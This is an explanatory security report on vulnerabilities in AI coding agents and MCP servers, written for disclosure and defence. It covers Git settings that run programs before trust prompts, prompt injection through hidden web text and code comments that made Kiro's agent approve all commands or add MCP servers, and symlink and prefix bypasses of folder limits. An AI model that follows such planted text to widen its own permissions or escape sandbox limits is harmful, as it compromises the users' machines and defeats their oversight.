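The developers of fish, a command shell, fixed the problem differently. Such shells can show the current Git branch in the command prompt, so they call Git whenever the user enters a project folder. Asking about trust at every change of folder would make a shell tiresome to use. Since version 3.4.0, fish has instead overridden the file-monitor setting each time it calls Git.

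Some vendors told Steven that Git was at fault because it should be safe to run on any folder. Steven disagreed, because the settings are useful features and only the calling program can check whether anyone has vouched for the folder. Git's security team largely agreed with him and planned no change. A fix in Git would have protected every tool at once, but broken the set-ups of people who rely on these settings. Without one, the developers of every new tool have to discover the problem themselves.

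### How the flaw returned in Claude Code

Anthropic had to fix this flaw in Claude Code more than once. Sonar researcher Yaniv Nizry described the first round in *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, which Sonar published on 30 April 2026. According to Nizry, Claude Code requested the project's status from Git before it showed the trust prompt, as VS Code had done. Anthropic moved this request to after the prompt in version 2.0.34, released in November 2025.

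Nizry then found that a later version, 2.0.50, still ran five other Git commands before the prompt. The file monitor could no longer be exploited, so Nizry looked for another setting that one of these commands would act on. The setting for the program that displays long output didn't work, because Git starts that program only when writing to a terminal, and Claude Code captured the output instead. The setting for an outside comparison program had no effect either, because Claude Code requested only the names of changed files. The third attempt succeeded because a project's settings could make Git verify the signatures on past changes and specify which program verified them.

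Nizry found that Claude Code's own project settings could also run commands before the user had answered the trust question, through hooks or through a setting that names a script for fetching the user's API key. Anthropic had fixed all of these problems by 16 December 2025, in version 2.0.71.

Six months later the file-monitor flaw was back. Manifold found it in version 2.1.193, released on 25 June 2026, and reported it the next day. Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate of one it had received the same day, and fixed the flaw by version 2.1.196. Paddo checked the changelog entries for both file-monitor fixes and for every version after the second fix. None mentioned Git or the trust prompt, so the changelog does not explain how the flaw came back.

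On 15 July Manifold reported another route, through a paid feature that reviews code in the cloud. This route depends on a different Git setting, which Manifold has not named, and also worked before the user saw the trust prompt. Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate of an internal ticket. The route still worked in version 2.1.252 when Manifold retested it on 1 September.

### Waiting for trust or filtering each call

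Microsoft and the fish developers had fixed this in different ways. A tool can wait until the user trusts the folder before running any Git command, or it can run Git immediately but override the dangerous settings each time. The table compares the two fixes in a hypothetical agent whose developers first protect its status check and later add a review feature.

| Situation | The agent runs no Git until the user trusts the folder | The agent overrides dangerous settings at each call |
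|---|---|---|
| The agent checks the project's status in an untrusted folder | Git does not run | Git runs, but the planted helper does not |
| The developers add a review feature and forget to protect its Git call | Git does not run | Git runs with all the project's settings and can start the planted program |
| An attacker uses a setting that the developers did not know was dangerous | Git does not run | Git can start the planted program |
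| The user has trusted the folder | Git runs with all the project's settings and can start the planted program | Git runs, but only without the settings on the developers' list |

Filtering works only if developers apply it to every Git call and it covers every dangerous setting. The author of a new feature that calls Git may not notice that the filter is missing, because the call works without it. In goose, the review command passed Git an option for how to print file names but did not override any of the project's settings.

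Something similar seems to have happened with Claude Code's cloud review. Manifold wrote that the review code did not strip the setting, and paddo infers that Anthropic was by then filtering at each call. According to paddo, Anthropic had added the review command after the fixes that followed Sonar's report.

A trust gate avoids this problem only if it covers all of Git. Microsoft switched off the entire Git extension, so the gate also covers any feature added to it later. Anthropic moved one request to after the prompt in version 2.0.34 and left five others before it. Gating commands one at a time has the same weakness as a filter, because someone has to remember to gate each new command.

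Filtering is more dependable if every Git call goes through one shared function that overrides the settings, because new features that use the function are protected automatically. Developers must still decide which settings to override, and few people drawing up a list of forbidden settings would have thought of Nizry's signature check. In a 2017 discussion of a possible safe mode for Git, King preferred a list of permitted settings, but expected that some harmless-looking setting on it might still prove exploitable. King also raised a more extreme option, in which Git would ignore almost all of a project's settings, and noted that this would break some features.

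One clear advantage of filtering is that it still works after the user has trusted the folder. Manifold advises agent developers to clean Git's settings on every background call, according to Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack*. An agent can use both repairs, and probably should, because developers often miss a call or a setting.

Recent versions of Claude Code filter Git settings that can run programs. In version 2.1.263 and later, grith found text that blanks the file-monitor setting, disables Git hooks and turns on the protection against embedded repositories. paddo tested version 2.1.259 in a folder that had never been trusted, and the planted script did not run. These checks do not show whether the cloud review route is closed, because that route used a different setting.

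### How the vendors responded

Manifold sent its reports between 26 June and 20 July 2026. The table combines the accounts by grith, paddo and The Hacker News. "Open" means the flaw still worked when Manifold retested on 1 September, and vendors may have released fixes since.

| Agent | Reported | Vendor's response | Status on 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, start-up | 26 June | Closed as a duplicate of a report from the same day | Fixed by 2.1.196 |
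| Claude Code, cloud review | 15 July | Closed as a duplicate of an internal ticket | Open in 2.1.252 |
| Codex | Date not given | Published three CVEs | Fixed in CLI 0.131.0 and in Desktop |
| Cursor | Date not given | Closed as a duplicate | Fixed, without an advisory that paddo could find |
| goose | 13 July | Acknowledged; CVE-2026-72718 | Fixed in 1.44.0 |
| Grok Build | 14 July | Closed as a duplicate of an earlier report | Open in 1.0.13 |
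| Hermes Agent | 20 July | None, after six attempts at contact | Open in 0.21.0; CVE-2026-71963 |
| Qwen Code | 7 July | Accepted by Alibaba's security team | Open in 0.22.3 |

By paddo's count, vendors closed five of the eight reports as duplicates. Other people had found several of the same flaws independently, so attackers could have too. A duplicate label does not mean that a fix is coming. xAI, the maker of Grok Build, closed Manifold's report as a duplicate of one it had already closed as "informative", a label for reports that a vendor considers to have no security impact.

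OpenAI gave the fullest public account. On 1 September it published three CVEs for Codex, each about a different Git setting, and credited three unrelated research groups:

- CVE-2026-19592 concerns the file monitor and affected both the command-line tool and the desktop app. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19592* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's description, which states that the helper ran outside Codex's command sandbox and could read, change or delete the user's files.
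- CVE-2026-19590 concerns the setting that tells Git where to find its hooks, and affected the desktop app.
- CVE-2026-19593 concerns filters, which are programs that convert a file's contents when Git stores it, and also affected the desktop app. According to OpenAI's text in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19593* (2026), opening a prepared folder was enough, with no trust prompt and no involvement of a model.

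The filter flaw came from Pwn2Own, a hacking contest. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting Remote Code* (2026) credits Satoki Tsuji of Ikotas Labs and gives 2 June as the date of the report to OpenAI.

Users of the desktop app need version 26.519.22136 or later on macOS, or 26.519.21041 or later on Windows (26.519.2081.0 for the Microsoft Store package). OpenAI advises anyone who cannot update to avoid opening archives or copied folders that still contain someone else's Git settings. It has not explained how it closed the file-monitor route. grith found no sign of Claude Code's override in a later version of the command-line tool, so OpenAI apparently closed the route another way.

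Secondary records of these flaws can mislead by making the filter flaw, with a CVSS score of 9.8, look far more dangerous than the file-monitor flaw, with a 7.3. The 9.8 does not seem to come from OpenAI, and it is based on a network attack that requires no action from the user. According to OpenAI's description, the user must open a folder that arrived with its Git settings intact.

OpenAI's text in HOL (2026) shows that a fix for the hooks flaw has existed since at least September, although the tracking service OffSeq leaves the "fixed in" field blank and suggests precautions until a fix is available. OffSeq had found no reports of exploitation as of 1 December 2026.

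### Cursor's set-up command

Manifold had published a related flaw in Cursor's command-line agent on 10 August, and this one did work through an ordinary clone. Unlike Cursor's editor in its default setting, this agent asks whether the user trusts a folder. It also offers worktrees, additional working copies of a project that keep the agent's edits separate from the developer's own files.

A new worktree contains only the files that Git tracks, so the agent has to prepare it, for example by installing packages. It took the setup commands from a tracked file in the project, which arrives with every clone. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification*, the agent passed the file's contents to a shell before it asked the user about trust. It also turned off the sandbox for this step, even if the user had explicitly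 switched it on. The flaw affected only people who started the agent with its worktree option.

Rosales reported this on 20 July 2026, and three days later Cursor released a build that runs the set-up commands only after the trust prompt. On 29 July, Cursor closed the report as "informative". According to Manifold, Cursor's reasons were that the victim has to clone or open an attacker's repository and that the report did not demonstrate a bypass of workspace trust.

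Manifold replied that people use Cursor precisely to work on repositories they have cloned. It also pointed to CVE-2025-64109, an earlier flaw in which another file from the same settings folder started an attacker's server when the user opened the project. That attack also needed a hostile repository, yet the flaw received a CVE and a severity score of 8.8. Cursor released the worktree feature five months after fixing that flaw.

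Cursor's other reason, that the set-up commands already waited for the user's answer, is hard to reconcile with its fix, which moved those commands behind the prompt. The fixed build is 2026.07.23-e383d2b. Cursor published no advisory and did not list the build in its July changelog, so it gave people on older versions no notice that they should update.

Some users would rather not have such checks. In *New /worktree command requires approval for setup steps*, a post on Cursor's forum, a developer reported as a bug that the editor now asked for approval before running setup steps such as installing packages. The prompt adds little protection when the developer's own team maintains the project, but the agent cannot tell such a project from a stranger's by looking at the setup file, since both contain the same kind of command.

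The July build did not change how the sandbox treats the set-up step. When Manifold published its findings in August, the step still ran without the sandbox once the user had trusted the folder. Users can avoid this with a documented option that skips the set-up.

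## Kiro: an agent that could rewrite its own settings

In the cases so far, the harmful setting was already in the project when the developer received it. A coding agent can also write such a setting itself after reading a stranger's text in a source file or on a web page, even in a project the developer has good reason to trust. Researchers reported flaws of this kind in Kiro in July 2025 and twice in February 2026.

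### How permission to write becomes permission to run

A coding agent's harness usually applies different rules to the tool for editing files and the tool for running commands. The first versions of Kiro let the agent edit files without asking the developer, but it had to ask before running any command that wasn't on a list of approved commands. Editing files is the agent's main job, and the developer can undo a bad edit. But this arrangement fails if the agent can also edit the list of approved commands.

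Suppose a developer asks Kiro to explain the temperature library, and a comment in the source code contains a stranger's instructions. If the model follows them, it requests an edit that adds a command to the list of allowed commands. The harness allows the edit because edits need no approval. The model then requests the command, and the harness runs it because it is on the list. Both checks work as designed, but the check on commands relies on a list that the agent has just changed.

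The researchers reached the same result in Kiro through three kinds of file.

| File | What it controls | When a change takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Editor settings in the project | Which commands the agent may run without asking | When the agent next requests a command |
| MCP configuration file, in the project or the user's home folder | Which programs Kiro starts as MCP servers | As soon as the agent saves the file |
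| Tasks file in the project | Which commands the editor runs for the project | When the user next opens the folder, if the task is set to run then |

The model can get a command run without issuing it directly by editing the MCP configuration file or the tasks file. Kiro then runs the command through a normal feature, so the rules for the agent's own commands do not apply.

### The first report and a partial repair

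Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, tested Kiro on 15 July 2025, the day AWS released it, and reported two flaws that day. *AWS Kiro*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes a test in which a comment in a small C program contained instructions for the agent. The user only had to ask Kiro about the code, not compile or run it. The agent changed the project's editor settings to approve every command, then opened the calculator. Rehberger also got the agent to add a server to the project's MCP configuration file, and the calculator opened as soon as the agent saved the file.

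Rehberger recommended that Kiro ask before writing files, and that AWS move sensitive options, such as the approved-command list, from the project to the user's profile. AWS released a fix in version 0.1.42 on 1 August but did not issue a CVE. It published a bulletin, AWS-2025-019, on 7 October.

That bulletin, AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), also covers prompt injection flaws in Amazon Q Developer. The assistant could run some file-search and network commands without asking, and the network commands could leak data through DNS, the system that translates site names into addresses. Updates on 17 and 29 July 2025 added a confirmation step for these commands.

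AWS wrote that the Kiro attack "requires local system access to inject instructions". This understates the risk. The instructions do have to reach Kiro, but the remote attacker Rehberger describes needs to control only data that Kiro processes, such as a downloaded source file.

The fix was also narrower than the flaw. AWS acknowledged that the attack worked in both of Kiro's modes, Autopilot and Supervised, but stated only that version 0.1.42 required confirmation in Supervised mode. Autopilot is the default, according to AWS's later documentation. AWS's *Privacy and security*, updated in May 2026, warns that Supervised mode is "a code review workflow, not a security control". It says the agent writes its changes to disk while it works, and the user reviews them at the end of the agent's turn. That review would come too late for an MCP configuration file that takes effect on saving. AWS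 did not state at what point the 2025 version asked for confirmation.

GitHub Copilot had a similar weakness that summer. The flaw mentioned earlier, which let the agent turn on automatic approval for itself, is CVE-2025-53773 (CVSS score 7.8). According to VexLint's *Prompt Injection*, Copilot wrote its changes to the project's settings straight to disk instead of presenting them for review. Liu and colleagues describe the same behavior as CVE-2025-62222, so readers who search for only one number may miss part of the record.

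Microsoft's fix required users to take explicit action to change the settings, while AWS described a confirmation step only for a mode that users had to select.

### The tasks file and CVE-2026-10591

On 2 February 2026, Kalendarov and colleagues at the security company Cymulate reported to AWS that Kiro's agent could still write to the project's editor settings folder without asking. Kiro is based on VS Code and had inherited its ability to run a task when a folder opens, but not the restriction that VS Code placed on its own agent's edits to those settings.

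The researchers planted instructions that led the agent to write a tasks file containing a command, which ran the next time the user opened the folder. They showed that text found through a web search could trigger the same edit. The command might run days after the agent read the text, which would make the cause harder to trace. The researchers also warned that one successful injection could affect several people, for example if a developer uploads the tasks file with other changes and passes it on to colleagues.

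AWS published bulletin 2026-037-AWS on 2 June 2026. AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) attributes the flaw to "insufficient access control restrictions in the file write tool" and describes attackers as remote and unauthenticated, meaning they need no account on the machine. The bulletin is more useful than the one on CVE-2026-4295 because it names the tool, the missing check and an example of an affected file. It lists version 0.11 as the fix and gives no workaround.

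AWS's release notes for that version, *MCP Registry Governance, Model Governance, and Document Attachments*, do not mention the fix, although the CVE record cites them. As with version 0.8.0, users could not tell from the notes that the update was urgent.

The original record, MITRE's *Kiro IDE Insufficient File Write Restrictions to Execution-Sensitive Paths* (2026), gives scores of 8.8 under CVSS version 3.1 and 8.6 under version 4.0. Amazon rated the attack vector as "network", presumably because a web page can deliver the instructions, but rated it as "local" for CVE-2026-4295. CISA's entry lists exploitation as "none".

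The record also contained an error in the field that automated scanners read. The field marked every version before 11 as affected, instead of every version before 0.11, so it included all the fixed versions. GCVE (2026), a public database of vulnerability records, shows that Amazon had corrected this by 20 October.

### A web page and the user-level MCP file

Nine days after Cymulate's report, researchers at the security companies Intezer and Kodem Security reported a third way for the agent to run a program. Fishbein (2026) describes the work, done with Eran Segal of Kodem, in *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary*. They targeted the MCP configuration file in the user's home folder, which is outside any project.

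The researchers built a web page that looked like ordinary programming documentation. It also contained instructions in white, one-pixel text, which a person would not see but the model received with the rest of the page. The attack then took these steps:

1. The user asked Kiro to fetch the page and follow the instructions on it.
2. Kiro asked for permission to fetch an unfamiliar address, and the user agreed.
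3. The model followed the hidden text and requested an edit to the user-level MCP configuration file.
4. Kiro made the edit without asking.
5. Kiro reloaded the file and started the server listed in it, which sent the computer's name, the user's name and the operating system to the researchers' test server.

Fishbein calls the user's request completely ordinary, and developers do ask agents to follow set-up guides. But the user told the model to act on the page's instructions, which probably made the attack easier than asking for a summary would have. Fishbein writes that asking for a summary could also trigger the attack, but the published demonstration does not include that case.

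The attack worked in Kiro 0.9.2 on macOS and 0.10.16 on Ubuntu. The researchers used Kiro's automatic model selection and, on macOS, also Qwen 3 Coder in Autopilot mode. Kiro sometimes ignored the hidden text or followed only part of it, but the attack succeeded within one or two attempts. Fishbein does not give the number of trials, so the results show that the attack was practical but do not establish a success rate.

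In some cases Kiro displayed a pop-up asking the user to approve the changed MCP configuration, but it reloaded the file whatever the user answered. Cato Networks (2025) had described a similar fault in Cursor, which saved the agent's suggested edit to its MCP file and started the server even if the user rejected the suggestion.

Kiro has another pop-up for environment variables, which may hold the developer's keys. According to AWS's documentation, when an MCP configuration refers to a variable the user has not approved, Kiro shows a warning and does not fill in the value. This protects secrets named in the file, but a harmful command can do damage without using any of them.

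The researchers reported the flaw through HackerOne, a service that handles such reports, on 11 February 2026. HackerOne passed it to AWS's disclosure team on 6 March. On 3 April, AWS replied that the latest release contained the fix, but it did not name the version. The researchers then tested version 0.11.130 and found that the attack no longer worked. They published their account on 20 July, and Fishbein wrote that Amazon had decided not to issue a CVE.

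Smith points out in *AWS Kiro Flaw Turned Hidden Web Text Into Code Execution* that the tests of two versions do not prove that every version between them behaved the same way. Smith found no public report of attackers using the flaw. Updating Kiro does not undo an earlier attack, so Smith advises users who let an older version read unfamiliar pages to check their MCP configuration files for servers they do not recognise.

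### Whether AWS has linked the two findings

Some later accounts treat the Intezer finding as CVE-2026-10591. The blog post *The Kiro MCP Config Rewrite* calls Intezer's publication the full disclosure of that CVE. The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026) adds the user-level MCP file to its description of the CVE and quotes Fishbein's findings alongside it.

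AWS has not publicly made this connection. In its bulletin, it gives the tasks file as an example, does not mention the MCP configuration file, and thanks only Cymulate. Amazon revised the CVE record in October, three months after Intezer's publication, but the record still credited only Cymulate.

| | Cymulate | Intezer and Kodem |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 2 February 2026 | 11 February 2026 |
| File the agent changed | Tasks file in the project | MCP configuration file in the home folder |
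| When the command ran | When the user next opened the folder | As soon as Kiro reloaded the file |
| Fixed version | 0.11, according to AWS | 0.11.130, confirmed by the researchers |
| Public notice from AWS | CVE-2026-10591 | None that names the finding |

A single fix may well have blocked both attacks. Both used the same tool, which wrote to a sensitive file without asking, and AWS's bulletin uses the words "such as", which allows for other files. AWS's documentation from May 2026 lists both the editor settings folder and MCP configuration files among the paths that need approval. But a shared fix would not show that AWS assigned the CVE to both findings. Fishbein's statement that Amazon declined to issue a CVE is more direct evidence on that question. Users who rely on the bulletin alone would know to look for an unfamiliar task, but not to check the MCP file in their home folder.

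### From asking to refusing

Under the rules AWS documented in May 2026, Kiro asks the user for approval before its agent writes to a protected path, in both Autopilot and Supervised modes. Protected paths include the editor settings folder, the .git folder and any file named mcp.json. If the user declines, the agent skips the edit and continues with its task. Unlike the end-of-turn review, this check happens before the edit is written to disk.

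Kiro 1.0 replaced the approved-command list with a broader set of permission rules. According to AWS's *What's new in 1.0*, the agent can read the project's files and run read-only Git commands by default, but Kiro asks before other actions, including file edits and MCP tool calls.

Kiro now refuses to let the agent edit its own settings, rather than asking the user for approval. AWS's *Permissions* states that Kiro always refuses these edits, both in the project's settings folder and in the one in the user's home folder. Users cannot turn off this refusal. Kiro still asks before the agent edits the editor settings folder, and users can turn off that prompt only in AWS's managed cloud sandbox, which keeps the work off their own machines.

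AWS now also stores the user's permission rules outside the project, much as Rehberger had recommended for the approved-command list. This stops a downloaded project from bringing its own rules. It would not have stopped the attack by Fishbein and Segal, because the file they used was already outside the project and the agent could write there too.

An agent can also change files by running a shell command, so a rule for the file-editing tool is not enough. AWS says that when Kiro's local command sandbox is active, the file rules also affect which paths a command can write to. Without the sandbox, protection depends more on the rules for running commands.

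### How often models follow planted text

The demonstrations in Kiro show that a model can follow a stranger's text, but not how often this happens. Day and colleagues measured the frequency in their main experiment, which covered 1,261 sessions and used the README instructions described earlier. They counted a success only if the planted script ran and printed two markers, so an agent that merely repeated the instruction did not count.

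Like Rehberger, they also planted instructions in source code, using ten of the projects. Attacks succeeded in 38% of sessions when the file was two folder levels down, where projects usually keep their main code. The rate fell to 24% at three levels and 8.5% at four, mostly because the agent opened fewer of the deeper files.

Position within a file also mattered. The agent followed a plain instruction 8% of the time when it was at the beginning of a README and 2% of the time when it was at the end. The researchers then disguised the instruction with imitations of the markers that separate system messages from other text in the model's input. The agent followed the disguised version 20% of the time when it was at the end of the file. The model's written reasoning sometimes referred to the disguised instruction as system instructions.

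The 8% figure is far below the 31% to 48% in the main experiment, although both tests used the same model and put the instruction at the beginning of a README. A rate measured in one set-up therefore doesn't reliably predict the rate in another.

Liu and colleagues tested Cursor and Copilot with several models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the weakness was not confined to one model. Neither study tested Kiro.

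A low success rate per session can still add up over many sessions. If each session has the same independent chance *p* of a successful attack, the chance of at least one success in *n* sessions is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Day and colleagues measured a success rate of 10.2% after adding a written security policy. At that rate, the chance of at least one success is 53% over seven sessions and 88% over twenty. Real sessions are not independent, since a model that resists one attack will probably resist a copy of it, but an attacker can vary the text and needs to succeed only once.

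### Whether the fault lies in the platform

Fishbein argues that the platform, meaning the harness, has to enforce the security boundary even when an attacker has fully convinced the model. Rehberger says the agent could also compromise the developer's machine without an attacker, through a hallucination, a hidden backdoor in the model or an attempt to complete a task.

Kiro's handling of edits supports both arguments. Suppose the developer of the temperature library asks for a documentation server, and the model adds one to the MCP configuration file but gets the server's package name wrong. If someone else has published a harmful package under that name, the affected versions of Kiro could download and start it. The harness carried out the model's file edits regardless of the reason for them, so a mistake by the model and a successful injection would have led to the same edit.

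The fix is further evidence. AWS described it to the researchers as code changes to Kiro, and Cymulate reported that the new version required approval for the sensitive paths. A model may still follow the hidden text, but the user must approve the edit before it happens. Anthropic describes the same division in Claude Code, where instructions affect what the model tries to do and the program enforces the permission rules.

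However, none of the three research teams reported Kiro changing these files by mistake. The flaw is in the design, so it would remain without an attacker, but how often an accident would cause harm is unknown. Accidental harm is probably much rarer than harm from an attack, because an attacker chooses a damaging command, while most mistaken entries would fail to start.

The model's weakness also remains a problem after the platform is fixed. When Liu and colleagues disabled the agent's direct access to the terminal, attacks could still succeed because the agent could put harmful instructions into source code that the developer would later run. Kiro can block edits to its own settings, but blocking all edits to source code would make it useless.

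A developer may approve a prompt to edit the configuration without reading the command, because adding an MCP server is a normal set-up step. The later rule avoids this risk by blocking the edit outright, but developers then have to add new servers themselves.

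## Anthropic's Filesystem server: folder limits checked as text

Kiro's agent could change an MCP configuration file in the user's home folder because nothing confined its file tool to the project. Other tools keep a list of allowed folders and refuse requests for anything outside them. This works only if the tool correctly compares each requested path with the list. In 2025, researchers found two errors in this comparison in the Filesystem MCP server, which Anthropic had published as an example for other developers.

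### A list of allowed folders

The Filesystem server lets the model in an AI application, such as Claude Desktop, read, write, edit, move and search for files on the user's computer, and list or create folders. Like other local MCP servers, it runs with the user's full permissions, so only the server's own check restricts the model to the allowed folders.

Users normally write the list into the command that starts the server. Glama's *Filesystem MCP Server*, a copy of the server's documentation, describes a newer method called roots, in which the AI application sends the list and can change it while the server runs. A list sent this way replaces the one in the command. The documentation recommends roots, but Model Context Protocol's *Roots* marks the feature as deprecated from the protocol version of 28 July 2026 and tells developers not to adopt it in new software.

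The official Model Context Protocol repository carries a warning that its servers are educational examples and "not production-ready solutions". The Filesystem server still had about 1.8 million downloads in one month in early 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms' *@modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem* page, although such counts include automated downloads and are a poor measure of the number of users.

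### Three paths and two comparisons

The first flaw, CVE-2025-53110, was that the server checked only whether the requested path began with the same characters as an allowed folder's path.

Suppose a developer keeps the temperature library in /home/ana/temps and lets the assistant use only that folder. The assistant then requests the library's README, a file in a neighbouring folder called temps-private, and notes.txt, which appears to be in the library but is a symbolic link to a tax file elsewhere.

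| Requested path | Canonical path | Plain comparison of leading characters | Comparison of canonical paths, folder by folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| /home/ana/temps/README.md | The same | Allowed | Allowed |
| /home/ana/temps-private/keys.txt | The same | Allowed, wrongly | Refused |
| /home/ana/temps/notes.txt | /home/ana/taxes/2025.txt | Allowed, wrongly | Refused |

The second request begins with all 15 characters of the allowed path. The plain comparison checks only those characters, so it misses the hyphen that makes this a different folder. The correct comparison splits both paths at the slashes and compares whole names. Because "temps" and "temps-private" differ, it refuses the request.

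Splitting the path doesn't help with the third request, because every folder name in it matches. The tool has to resolve links by asking the operating system for the canonical path, and compare that instead. It still has to split the canonical path, because the second file's begins with the same 15 characters.

Model Context Protocol's *path_security* documents a helper for Python servers that takes both steps. It resolves the allowed folder as well as the requested path. On macOS, for example, /tmp is a link to /private/tmp, so a tool that resolved only the requested path would refuse files it should allow. The helper also rejects a request that is an absolute path, because Python would otherwise silently discard the allowed folder when joining the two.

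Comparing paths as text could expose files even without an attacker. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server* gives the example of a user who shares a finance folder called "data" and also exposes "data-archived" next to it. Developers often name copies and backups this way. But an attacker who wanted a particular file outside the shared folder needed its path to begin with the same text as the shared folder's path.

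### How the server overruled its own link check

The second flaw, CVE-2025-53109, removed that restriction. Elad Beber, in *EscapeRoute*, shows that the server did resolve symbolic links and did notice when one led outside the allowed folders. It then let the request through anyway. For notes.txt in the example, the affected versions would have done the following:

1. The server compares the requested path with the list and finds that it begins correctly.
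2. It asks the operating system for the canonical path and receives the location of the tax file.
3. It finds that this location is outside the allowed folder and raises an "access denied" error.
4. Its error-handling code catches the error and checks the folder that contains the link. This is the allowed folder, so the check passes.
5. The server opens notes.txt, and the operating system follows the link to the tax file.

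The code in step 4 was needed for when the model asks to create a file. Such a file has no canonical path yet, so the server has to check the folder that will contain it. But the code ran after any error, including the server's own refusal, when it should have run only if the file did not exist.

In Beber's demonstration, a user with few rights on a shared computer created a folder whose name began with the allowed folder's name, and put a link in it to a protected system file. Claude, running for a user with more rights, then read the file through the link. The demonstration used both flaws, but Beber notes that a link inside the allowed folder would also have worked.

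In Beber's demonstration, the attacker typed the requests to Claude and created the symbolic link by hand, so the demonstration did not test whether a stranger's text could have started the attack. The server's documentation lists no tool for creating links, so a remote attacker would have needed another way to put one on the machine, such as a downloaded Git repository or archive, both of which can contain symbolic links. The attacker would also have had to get the model to open the link, for example through indirect prompt injection. Both steps are plausible for a coding agent, but they make the attack harder than the one demonstrated.

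During the test, Claude compared the folder it had just used with the list of allowed folders and said the mismatch might be a "security vulnerability". The server had already carried out the request.

### From writing a file to running a program

The Filesystem server has no tool for running commands, but an attacker could make the operating system start a program by writing to the right file. This is similar to the attack using Kiro's tasks file, except that in Kiro the editor starts the program.

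Beber used macOS launch agents, which are small files in a particular folder that each describe a program for macOS to start, often when the user logs in. A link in the folder the server accepted pointed to a new file in the launch agents folder. Claude wrote the file through the link, and the calculator opened at the next login.

The program runs with the rights of the user who logs in. Beber warns of a complete takeover of the machine if the server runs as administrator. Beber also writes that people often run such tools with elevated rights, but gives no figures.

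### Changes between the check and the write

Even a correct comparison is valid only at the moment of the check. If another program replaces an ordinary file with a symbolic link just afterwards, the server may follow the link and write to a file it would otherwise have refused. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw like the one in folder trust, except that the attacker has only a fraction of a second and must already be able to change files on the machine.

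According to Miggo, which analysed the server's security patch, the maintainers also closed this gap for file writes. To create a new file, the server now uses an operation that fails if anything already exists at that path, including a link. To change an existing file, it writes the new text to a temporary file and renames that file into place. Renaming replaces a link instead of following it, so the file the link points to is unchanged.

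These operations protect only the last name in a path, so an attacker might instead replace one of the folders above it. Model Context Protocol describes its Python helper's link check as "point-in-time" for this reason, and recommends further protection from the operating system where other programs may change the folders at the same time. CodeQL's *Potential file system race condition*, a page in the documentation for GitHub's code-analysis tool, advises developers to use file descriptors instead of names where possible. A file descriptor refers to a file that a program has already opened, and it keeps pointing to that file even if someone changes what the name leads to. Repeating the check is not a dependable substitute, because an attacker can use a long, winding path to slow each check and make the switch in time.

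### Two discoveries and one fix

Beber found both flaws on 30 March 2025 and reported them the same day. Anthropic acknowledged the report on 1 May. On 1 June, Johann Rehberger reported the flaw in the plain comparison after a quick look at the public source code, so it was evidently easy to find. Anthropic replied that it was already tracking the problem, and Rehberger credits Beber with reporting it first. Anthropic released the fix on 1 July, three months after Beber's report.

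A larger rewrite that added support for roots also fixed the flaw. Rehberger, who worked on file systems at Microsoft early in their career, considers it a classic flaw and writes that MCP servers often have types of flaws that had become rare elsewhere.

The official records differ slightly on the fixed version. OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) gives 0.6.4 or 2025.7.01, while the project's advisory for the other flaw, in OSV's *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025), gives 0.6.3 and 2025.7.1. The project was then switching from ordinary version numbers to dates. Both Beber and GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) recommend installing 2025.7.1. Developers who copied the example's path check into their own servers have to correct it themselves.

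Both flaws have an official CVSS 4.0 score of 7.3 and identical vectors, although one exposed folders with similar names and the other exposed every file the user could open. Beber rated the link flaw 8.4 in a post reproduced by Intruder, a vulnerability tracker.

### Similar errors in Claude Code, Cursor and AWS servers

Vendors have since disclosed path-checking flaws in other AI tools. The table compares them with the two in the Filesystem server.

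| Flaw | What the check failed to recognise | Fixed in | Official CVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-53110, Filesystem server | A neighbouring folder whose name began the same way | 2025.7.1 | 7.3 (version 4.0) |
| CVE-2025-53109, Filesystem server | A link leading out of the folder, after an error | 2025.7.1 | 7.3 (version 4.0) |
| CVE-2025-54794, Claude Code | A neighbouring folder whose name began the same way | 0.2.111 | 7.7 (version 4.0) |
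| CVE-2025-59944, Cursor | Another spelling of a protected file's path | 1.7 | 8.1 (version 3.1) |
| CVE-2026-18953, AWS Transform MCP Server | Not disclosed | 0.1.5 | 6.3 (version 4.0); 8.6 (version 3.1) |

Claude Code had the same faulty comparison as the Filesystem server. In MITRE's *Claude Code Research Preview has a Path Restriction Bypass* (2025), published on 5 August, Anthropic attributes the flaw to "prefix matching instead of canonical path comparison". An attacker needed a folder whose name began with the project folder's name, or a way to create one, and had to get untrusted text into the model's input. GitLab's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025) reproduces Anthropic's advisory, in which the company thanks Beber for this report too and states that current users were unaffected. Claude Code normally updates itself, so most people had the fix before they could read about the flaw.

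The CVSS vector for the Claude Code flaw places all the harm on the vulnerable system, while the vector for the Filesystem server places the loss of confidentiality and integrity on "subsequent systems", as if the server were one system and the user's files another. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025) also lists a CVSS version 3 score of 9.1 for the Claude Code flaw, which would move it from "high" to "critical".

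In 2026 Anthropic fixed another Claude Code flaw involving symbolic links, this time in its handling of worktrees, according to Intruder.

Cursor's flaw involved a list of protected files rather than a list of allowed folders. Cursor asked for confirmation before its agent changed certain settings files, such as the project's MCP configuration file, and recognised them by the exact spelling of their paths, including capitalisation. Windows and macOS normally ignore capitalisation in paths. If the agent requested a protected file with different capitalisation, Cursor found no match and skipped the confirmation, and the operating system wrote to the file. MITRE's *Cursor IDE* (2025) confirms that an attacker could use this, through prompt injection, to run code on the victim's machine.

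An unfamiliar spelling of a path is more dangerous when a tool checks it against a list of protected files than against a list of allowed folders. If the tool can't match the path to a protected file, it lets the request through, whereas if it can't match the path to an allowed folder, it refuses the request, which is inconvenient but safe.

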